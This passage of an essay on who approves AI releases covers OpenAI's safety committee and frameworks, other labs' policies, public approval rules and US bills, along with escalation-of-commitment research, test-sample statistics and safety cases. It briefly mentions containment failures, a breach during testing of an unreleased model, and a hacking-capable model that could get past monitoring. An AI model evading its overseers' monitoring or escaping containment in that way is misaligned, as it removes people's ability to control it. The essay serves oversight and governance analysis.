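The memorandum also protects the committee's independence. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. An ordinary company policy lacks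 these protections, since the executives who wrote it can usually change it.

Kolter has testified that the committee has used its power to delay models, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee was well placed to oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required a second director to be serving only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI's website profiles as a customer. OpenAI had also not disclosed how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

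The staffing problem seems to me the most serious of these for anyone designing a similar committee, because members can't make good use of a veto unless they know what is happening.

It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures before the Hugging Face incident. Such a committee needs a few analysts of its own and a way for employees to reach it without going through the executives it oversees.

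In a November 2026 blog post on how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. The new wording could be loose drafting, or it could mean that the group no longer reviews some decisions.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It treats responsibility differently from the first.

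| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The CEO or a designated person makes the final decisions | OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California, OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capabilities and safeguards for each covered deployment | Gives recommendations that inform the written case for accepting a risk |
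| Oversight | The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Changes to the document | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department runs the process, and the committee and the Irish board see material changes |

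The newer framework's short section on responsibility names companies, not people, so a regulator can learn from it whom to fine, but an employee cannot learn who can stop a launch. Another passage has the same gap as NIST's MANAGE 1.1. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use when residual risk is acceptable, but does not say who approves it. OpenAI refers the reader to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

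Appendix B, which predates the restructuring, describes the Safety and Security Committee as part of a single OpenAI board and does not mention the committee's right to halt a release. To find out who can refuse a model, an outsider therefore needs the April 2025 appendix, an October 2025 memorandum and an unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the company.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one, which is a fair description of the change to the advisory group's role. The older framework makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the newer one, the group's recommendations are taken into account "as available and appropriate". But the newer framework covers much smaller disasters, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks that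 OpenAI assesses. It also has legal force, since California can penalize OpenAI for failing to follow it.

When releasing the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs. It had apparently published neither document by early December 2026. The old Preparedness Framework is a poor fit for OpenAI's current models. Under it, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the document before any model reached that level, but the Astra model may have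 reached it in August.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Most developers of frontier models promise some oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external mechanisms, as a feature the policies share. But the policies differ in how precisely they name the approver.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, was the most specific about who decides. The CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model could proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust could then object in time, but the policy gave them no formal veto over each release.

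Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the decision to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples. That wording suits a large company that often reorganizes, but an employee could not tell from it which council had to agree. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or to their delegates. Staff had to make the case to them that the model's risk was low or medium after safeguards and that its benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

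All three companies kept the decision with their own senior people. In those documents, nobody outside management had the kind of right to halt a release that OpenAI's committee gained in October 2025.

### Where the risk staff should sit

An approver depends on the people who assess the risks. Organizations disagree about whether to put these people in a central team or inside the teams that build the product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved toward putting them inside the product teams.

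In July OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left the company.

The Financial Times reported that, at the end of that month, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied the team had been disbanded and said the research leaders for each subject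 all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether it still counts as a team.

The case for a central team is that it sees all the risks together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A specialist in biological weapons who relied on that monitoring might not know that the cyber team had begun to doubt it. A central team also gives regulators and employees someone to hold accountable for a decision. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI has not said who now makes the decision when a model reaches a critical threshold.

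Supporters of embedded staff reply that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Its members assess models they don't work on every day, and may hear about a design choice months after the engineers made it. Many security departments have moved their specialists into product teams for this reason.

Early in August, days after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its cyber capabilities. The Next Web took this as a sign that somebody could still stop a model, but it is weak evidence that the new structure works, because the tests and thresholds behind the decision date from the old one. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team and left in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". The preparedness team was the third safety team OpenAI had broken up, after the superalignment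 and AGI readiness teams.

The argument is easier to settle if where analysts work is separated from who decides their pay and promotion. An analyst can sit with the engineers every day and still report to a head of risk who isn't responsible for delivering launches. OpenAI has kept part of this separation, because the subject leaders report to the head of safety. But the head of safety reports to an executive who is responsible for both safety and research. The Safety Advisory Group could still combine the separate assessments, which makes it more important that every high-risk decision reaches the group.

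### Public rules that name the approver

Some governments do not let the organization that wants to use a system choose who approves it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, bases the choice of approver on the stakes. A federal department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about any system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. In the 2019 version, systems on levels I and II needed no special approval to operate. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

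This saves ministers' time for the systems that can do the most damage. It also gives departments a reason to score their systems low, as any intake form does. To counter this, the directive requires departments to publish their assessments and to have outside experts or qualified peers review systems above level I.

Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The change makes sense because officials must first judge whether a design could work and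 later whether the finished weapon does.

The directive exempts some weapons, such as those that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack while a human operator supervises them. In cases of urgent military need, the reviews can be waived, but only by a very senior official, the deputy secretary of defense.

Civilian agencies in the US got a looser rule in April 2025, when the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The officer must track these waivers and report them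 to the budget office. Whoever grants waivers in effect approves the systems that don't comply, so it's sensible for somebody outside the agency to see those decisions.

In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. According to the guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer should not gain from a model's approval, must understand the model, and needs enough standing for others to act on the criticism.

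The same test of competence, incentives and influence works well for an AI review board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should pass easily on competence. It is weaker on incentives, because its members are company leaders appointed by the CEO, and on influence, because the CEO can decide without them. The Safety and Security Committee has plenty of formal influence and better incentives, but it has no known staff, so it may struggle to understand each model in time.

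### Bills that would let the US government refuse

The US government had some say over frontier models in 2026, although no law required its formal approval. In early summer it ended a standoff with Anthropic by lifting export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes talks between the White House and developers about voluntary standards for new releases, which followed an executive order in June. According to Yeniçağ, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after getting approval from the authorities. Several bills would give the government's role a legal basis, but none had become law by December 4, 2026.

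Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new under secretary would license independent organizations to assess developers. In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

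The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill, which covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others.

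*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were under consideration by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay the release. If the government can only block models, a model is released unless an official acts in time. For an agency with few experts and many models to examine, that default may matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

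Outside authorities usually know too little about the system they are judging, and the SAFE AI Act does the most of the three bills to address this. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations for testing. Testing would therefore start earlier than it would under a check at release, though perhaps still not during research. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

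Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something similar on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline included risk assessments before training or internal deployment, independent testing, and government authority to block unsafe models. He also raised the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would leave an approver little to decide, because Congress would already have refused the whole class of systems.

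Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, even if Congress passed the bill quickly, developers' own approvers would still make most decisions about frontier models.

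## Set the conditions for approval in advance

An approver finds it hardest to refuse a system just before launch. By then a team has spent months on the work, managers have promised a date, and most test results leave some room for interpretation. An approver who never said what result would justify a no-go can look at an error rate slightly above the limit and sincerely believe it is close enough. Writing the conditions down before the results arrive removes some of that freedom.

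Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a course of action despite bad news about it. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people manage an invented product. This evidence applies to AI launches only by analogy, though the decisions in the experiments closely resemble go/no-go decisions.

### Experiments on failing products

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied whether senior executives would stop a new product that was failing after launch. The executives leaned strongly toward keeping it. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, cites an earlier version of this research, in which all 15 people in the baseline group, who had approved the launch themselves, kept the product. Participants who stayed committed read negative information as positive 133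 times out of 136.

The researchers then tested five ways of reducing the bias. Better information did little, and so did asking executives at launch to choose their own stopping rule. Committing executives at launch to a stopping rule that somebody else had already set worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked marginally better still. Neither remedy removed the bias completely. For a launch review, this suggests that the team should not set its own approval criteria, and that the approver should preferably be someone who did not start the project.

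Schmidt's own experiment followed a project through three gates. The 285 participants were business people on executive MBA programs who averaged about seven years of work experience. Each managed a fictional car sensor project for a company whose top management required a 30% market share and a profit. They all saw the same figures, which got steadily worse.

| | Gate after market assessment | Gate after development and testing | Review after launch |
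|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% (forecast) | 24% (forecast) | 19% (actual) |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
| Cost of continuing | $3.2 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |

About half the participants had picked the sensor themselves, and the others had inherited it from a predecessor. At the first gate, 84.4% of those who had picked it chose to continue, against 69.4% of those who had inherited it. A manager could defend continuing at that point, since the forecast was only two points short and still showed a profit. The gap between the groups is harder to justify, because both had the same product. By the review after launch the gap had closed, but about 42% of those who had picked the sensor still wanted to continue, though the product was losing money.

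Participants also kept a more innovative product going for longer. At the second gate, 43.3% continued with a radically new sensor and 29.6% with a slightly improved one, even though the forecasts were identical. Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, suggest that managers are reluctant to end a really new product because of the excitement it creates inside the company. Developers of frontier models probably face a strong form of this problem.

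Every participant in Schmidt's experiment knew the 30% target from the start, and roughly three quarters continued at the first gate anyway. Schmidt concluded that imposed targets had not reduced commitment. Because everyone had a target, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, but it does show that people will disregard a target when nobody has said what must happen if they miss it. In the executives' experiment, the rule that worked was one they had committed to in advance.

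A stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue a project when the result falls just short of it. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a case about a maker of car emission valves. Some learned of a stopping rule that required the new valve to hold at least 25% of the market. After two years it held 23.75%. Students who knew the rule judged this performance less harshly, thought the goal more attainable, and were more likely to continue than students who didn't. Bringing in a new decision-maker helped only when there was no rule. Liang attributes the effect to the rule becoming a goal in itself, since people try harder when a goal is near. The experiment tested a non-binding rule, however, because students were free to continue after missing the 25%. An approver can reduce the risk by writing down that a result just short of the threshold counts as a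 failure.

Bringing in a new decision-maker may not prevent escalation. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, trace some escalation to optimistic early beliefs that people keep using after worse news arrives, even if they did not make the original decision. A new approver who starts with the team's business case may therefore adopt its optimism, so reading the test results first is a simple precaution.

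The best evidence from real decisions comes from bank lending. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment on commercial loans. But some lenders resisted giving a borrower a worse risk rating when it would bring intervention from the bank, and they then committed more to that borrower. An AI team could similarly avoid intervention by recording a serious error as a minor one.

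Not every experiment has found the bias. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people making advertising and product-design decisions. They tested whether people would rather reinvest in projects that are doing badly than in projects that are doing well. That is a stronger claim than that people are slow to stop their own failing projects. The result is still a reason not to assume that every approver is biased, but setting conditions in advance takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if the bias is modest.

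### What must be met and what is weighed

A system should have to meet some conditions regardless of its other strengths, while other considerations only count for or against it. Combining the two in one score lets a benefit offset a danger. Suppose reviewers rate a system from one to five on savings, speed, ease of use and safety, and require an average of 3.5. A system that scores 5, 5, 4 and 1 averages 3.75 and passes, despite having the lowest possible safety score.

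A hypothetical benefits office wants an AI system to draft decisions on claims, which caseworkers will check and sign. It sets three conditions for approval: serious errors in no more than 0.3% of drafts, a correct legal reason in every refusal letter, and a way to return to the old process within a day. The office will also weigh the hours saved, the clarity of the letters and the running costs, but these can't make up for failing any of the three conditions.

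To decide which items should be mandatory, the office can ask whether it would refuse a system that failed the item but was excellent in every other way. Few items should be mandatory, because a long list can lead the office to reject good systems. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 36% chance of passing all of them.

The office also has to define a serious error before anyone counts one. It might choose any draft that would wrongly refuse a claim or change a payment by more than $50 a month. Without a definition, the team and the reviewers will argue about whether each error is serious when they already know how many the system is allowed. It is better for people outside the team to classify the errors without knowing the running total.

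If the office decides 50,000 claims a year, the 0.3% limit allows 150 drafts with serious errors, and a limit of 0.1% would allow 50. Caseworkers will catch some of these, but they may come to trust the drafts and check them less carefully, so the office counts errors before correction. Somebody with authority has to accept the number as the office's risk tolerance. If the office knows the error rate of its existing process, that rate is a sensible comparison.

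### How many cases to test

The office can't check every draft the system will write, so it has to infer the error rate from a sample. Suppose it checks n independent cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound, since any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean cases therefore give an upper bound of 0.3%.

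Requiring a sample with no serious errors would often reject good systems. A system with a true serious error rate of 0.1%, a third of the limit, would make at least one serious error in 1,000 cases about 63% of the time. The office therefore tests 2,200 cases and passes the system if it makes at most two serious errors.

Under this plan, the chance of finding two or fewer errors is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2), where λ = n × p is the expected number of errors. This is the Poisson formula, which suits rare events in large samples.

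- At a true rate of 0.3%, λ is 6.6. The chance of passing is e^(−6.6) × (1 + 6.6 + 21.78), or about 4%.
- At a true rate of 0.1%, λ is 2.2. The chance of passing is e^(−2.2) × (1 + 2.2 + 2.42), or about 62%, so the office refuses the system about 38% of the time.

The plan protects claimants well but is rather hard on developers, because it often refuses systems that are within the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, for example, passes only about 19% of the time. A larger sample reduces the number of good systems refused while keeping the chance of approving a system at the limit to 5% or less.

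| Cases tested | Serious errors allowed | Chance of approving a system with a 0.3% rate | Chance of refusing a system with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5% | 63% |
| 2,200 | 2 | 4% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 6 | 5% | 11% |
| 6,000 | 10 | 3% | 4% |

If an experienced caseworker needs 20 minutes to check a draft, checking 2,200 cases takes about 730 hours and checking 6,000 takes 2,000. The extra 1,270 hours mostly benefit the developer of a good system, and also the office if it badly needs the help. Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how much harm refusing a good system by mistake would do. If the team can repair and retest the system in a month, the smaller sample may be enough.

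Three errors in 2,200 cases is an observed rate of 0.14%, well under the 0.3% limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.35%. This evidence is too weak to establish that the system is good enough, although it doesn't show that the system is bad, so under the plan the decision is no-go. Someone on the team will point out that 0.14% is less than 0.3%, so the office should decide before testing whether the observed rate or the upper bound has to be under the limit.

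It also needs a rule on retests. A system with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 4% chance of passing a single test, but about an 18% chance of passing at least once in five tests on new samples. The office could allow at most two retests, each on fresh cases and only after the team has identified and changed something.

The chance that an approved system is bad depends on what teams submit, and it can be much higher than 4%. If nine in ten submitted systems had a true rate of 0.3% and the rest had a true rate of 0.1%, about 37% of the approved systems would have the higher rate. Good screening at earlier gates therefore makes an approval at the last gate more trustworthy.

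### Where the calculation fails

All these figures are valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the claims the system will handle. Suppose the office tests on last summer's files, which contain no claims for winter heating support. If such claims make up 5% of the live work and the system makes serious errors in 6% of them, they add 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. A system with a 0.1% error rate in the test would then have a real rate of about 0.4%. Leaving out files that are hard to read has a similar effect, because the system probably makes more mistakes on them.

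An acceptable average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If 4% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 2,200 contains about 88 of them. Even with no errors in those 88 cases, the upper bound on the group's error rate is 3.4%, more than ten times the limit. The office has to sample extra cases from that group to get a useful estimate.

The cases must also be independent. If the team makes 2,200 test cases by changing names and dates in 100 real files, the office learns little more than it would from the 100. Missed errors make a system more likely to pass. If checkers notice only 80% of serious errors, a system with a true serious-error rate of 0.3% passes about 10% of the time instead of 4%.

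The calculation doesn't apply to hostile users, because a random sample measures how often errors happen by chance, whereas an attacker looks for an input that causes an error and then uses it repeatedly. Suppose one in 10,000 versions of an uploaded document makes the system draft an approval that the claimant doesn't deserve. The office would probably never see one in 2,200 cases. A fraudster who used a script to try 10,000 versions would have about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then sell it to others. The office needs a separate condition for deliberate misuse, such as that skilled testers with a stated amount of time and access fail to produce a false approval.

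### Accepting the risk that remains

A system that passes all its tests still carries residual risk. The office accepts that some claimants will receive a wrong decision, and that its test may have missed something. It can allow for what the test missed by adding a safety margin. If the office expects live claims to be harder than the test cases, it can require an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.3%. With two errors allowed, this would raise the sample to about 3,150 cases.

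Developers of frontier models rarely have an error rate to compare with a limit, because the events they worry about have never happened, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must still decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable (a "systemic risk acceptance determination").

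OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does this for some risks by defining three tiers of capability. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small organizations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against relatively well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI has not yet set any for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring after release.

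Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for the dangerous abilities. It decides beforehand what score would indicate that a model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as attacks by expert testers and evaluations by outside organizations. It then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

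OpenAI decides whether the residual risk is acceptable by considering how large and how probable the harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Any organization could copy this last step so that the people who monitor a system know what should reopen the approval.

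OpenAI applies safety margins in two ways. It treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users with better tools or techniques may get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

The framework does not specify which safeguards make a given tier acceptable, or how likely a disaster must be before OpenAI refuses to deploy. So nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check one of the company's acceptance decisions, whereas anyone can check whether the benefits office found more than two errors in 2,200 cases.

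### Fixed thresholds or judgment

The experiments on failing products are the best argument for fixed thresholds. People who have invested in a project read bad news as good news, and a holistic judgment makes this easy. A reviewer under pressure can also point to a threshold instead of winning an argument with a senior colleague. If the threshold is public, outsiders can see when an organization breaks it.

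People who prefer judgment to fixed thresholds point out that someone has to set the thresholds before knowing what the system can do. The tests only approximate the real danger, and a team that knows the pass mark can tune a system to it. A model might pass every test and still show alarming behavior in the logs, or fail because of a fault in the testing software. OpenAI's framework considers how sound each test was, which a fixed score cannot reflect.

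Both arguments are good, but they concern different mistakes. Fixed thresholds protect mainly against approving a system for bad reasons, while judgment is most useful for noticing a danger that nobody wrote a test for. An organization can therefore let reviewers use their judgment to refuse a system that has met every condition, but not to approve one that has missed a condition. This rule will sometimes block a good system because a condition was badly chosen. The remedy is to change the condition openly, with the agreement of somebody outside the team, and then test again.

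OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Announcing an exception in advance is better than inventing one later. But the pressure to release is greatest when a competitor launches, so the people who feel that pressure most should not be the ones who judge the risk.

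### When the answer is "cannot rule it out"

In August 2026 OpenAI got an uncertain result of this kind. Its tests of Astra, then unreleased, showed large advances in cybersecurity and in programming with little supervision. The company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, which it reserves for abilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

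The finding was preliminary and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it still took precautions, as it had in 2025 when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. During Astra's development, OpenAI had begun to isolate test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, strengthen the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and add monitoring. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet these requirements. OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before deployment.

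It was right to act before the evidence was conclusive, because proof that Astra was Critical might have come only after it broke into something. The benefits office also acts on inconclusive evidence when it refuses a system with three errors. In both cases, the developer has to show that a danger is absent.

OpenAI had not yet made its promised update to the Preparedness Framework, which still contained no safeguards for the Critical level. Not For Private Gain therefore described the precautions for Astra as "improvised at the moment of need". The group also wrote that OpenAI had designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, but the company's announcement did not go that far. The criticism holds either way, because a company that treats a possibly Critical model as dangerous needs to know in advance what to do with it.

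The uncertain wording also left OpenAI with a choice. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, as OpenAI's practice with safety margins suggests, then under the framework's rule on halting development, the company should have stopped all further work on Astra until it had specified suitable safeguards. If it doesn't count, OpenAI was free to continue the work that met its new requirements. The 2025 document could have settled this with one sentence stating what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

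Most of the measures OpenAI took in August did not depend on how Astra worked or what it could do. Isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights are sensible for any model that might be good at hacking, and OpenAI could have listed them a year earlier as the minimum. Nobody could have written a complete set of safeguards for Astra in 2025, before those details were known, but with the minimum already set, the company could have spent August working out what was unusual about the model.

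OpenAI's statement later that month on slowing its training left much still to be specified. OpenAI now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training" and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing Preparedness Framework. An approver can't use "stronger evidence" as a condition until someone has stated how strong it must be.

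## Gather the evidence and have it challenged

Once an organization has set its conditions for approval, the team that wants to launch has to show that its system meets them. It does this in a review file, a set of documents that reviewers read before their meeting. A complete file has about nine items. The table lists each item with the question it answers for the approver and the closest question or advice in NIST's Playbook, mostly from the *Manage* chapter and the *Measure* chapter, which covers testing.

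| Item in the file | Question it answers | Nearest question or advice in the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose and limits | What is the system for, and what should nobody use it for? | Which goals the organization expects to achieve |
| Comparison with present practice | Is it better than what people do now, or than a simpler change? | Which alternatives use less automation, or none |
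| Test results | Does it do what the statement of purpose promises? | Whether the metrics fit the system's goals and constraints |
| Results by affected group | For whom does it work worst? | How the organization found and reduced bias, including bias in its data |
| Impact assessment | What happens to people when it is wrong? | Whether the system could harm people, and what the team did about it |
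| Adversarial testing | What can somebody do who wants it to fail? | Which adversarial and stress tests the organization ran |
| Security and legal findings | Could it leak data or break the law? | Whether anyone checked it against laws and standards and assessed its effects on privacy |
| Monitoring plan | Who will notice if it gets worse? | Who maintains, re-verifies and updates it after release |
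| Tested way to withdraw it | How quickly can the organization do without it? | How to deactivate a system that performs badly (MANAGE 2.4) |

NIST refers readers to *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* for most of its documentation questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, published the framework in 2021 and grouped its practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The purpose statement, impact assessment and legal findings fall mostly under governance, the tests under data and performance, and the last two items under monitoring. GAO wrote partly for auditors, who come in later and don't know the team. A team can check whether its file is clear to such readers by asking a colleague from another department to read it and explain what the system does and how well it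 works.

Most of NIST's questions call for a description, and a team can accurately describe poor work. One question begins "What testing, if any", so "none" would be a complete answer. An approver can use the file only if each answer appears next to the condition it is meant to satisfy.

Test results mean little without a comparison. The hypothetical benefits office could mix caseworkers' past decisions with the system's drafts and have checkers mark them all without knowing which is which. It should also consider a cheaper change, such as better letter templates.

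NIST also wants teams to record which metrics they considered but did not use, which risks they will not measure, and why. A reviewer can learn more from these notes than from the headline score. If a team tried five measures of accuracy and reported only the best one, the approver should know about the other four, even though the team hasn't lied.

Withdrawal needs a rehearsal because it gets harder as a system succeeds. The benefits office handles 50,000 claims a year, or about 200 each working day. If writing a decision by hand takes an hour and checking a draft takes 20 minutes, the old process needs about 29 caseworkers and the new one about 10. A year after launch, the office may have moved the other 19 to different jobs. It would be unable to return to the old process within a day, as its own condition requires, even if the off switch worked. The office could find this out by switching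 the system off for a day each year.

### How a safety case works

Unlike a stack of test reports, a safety case shows how the results support a decision, because its author has to connect a claim to the evidence through an explicit argument and then list the known doubts.

The benefits office could start with the claim that, in the first year, at most 100 of its 50,000 letters will contain a serious error that began in a draft. The argument has two steps. The system makes serious errors in no more than 0.3% of drafts, or 150 a year, and caseworkers catch at least a third of them, which leaves at most 100. The test described in the previous section supports the first step. To support the second, the office runs a trial in which it plants 100 faulty drafts in the caseworkers' ordinary work, and they catch 70.

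The author then writes down the doubts. The caseworkers knew that a trial was under way, so they may have read more carefully than usual, and people tend to trust a system more the longer it behaves well. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 25%, about 112 letters would go out with serious errors and the claim would be false. The reviewers now know that the catch rate matters most, so they can make approval conditional on planting 30 faulty drafts every month and reopening the decision if caseworkers catch fewer than half.

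Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that it had missed the key dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Whoever writes a safety case usually wants approval, so it is sensible to have somebody else write the best case for refusal.

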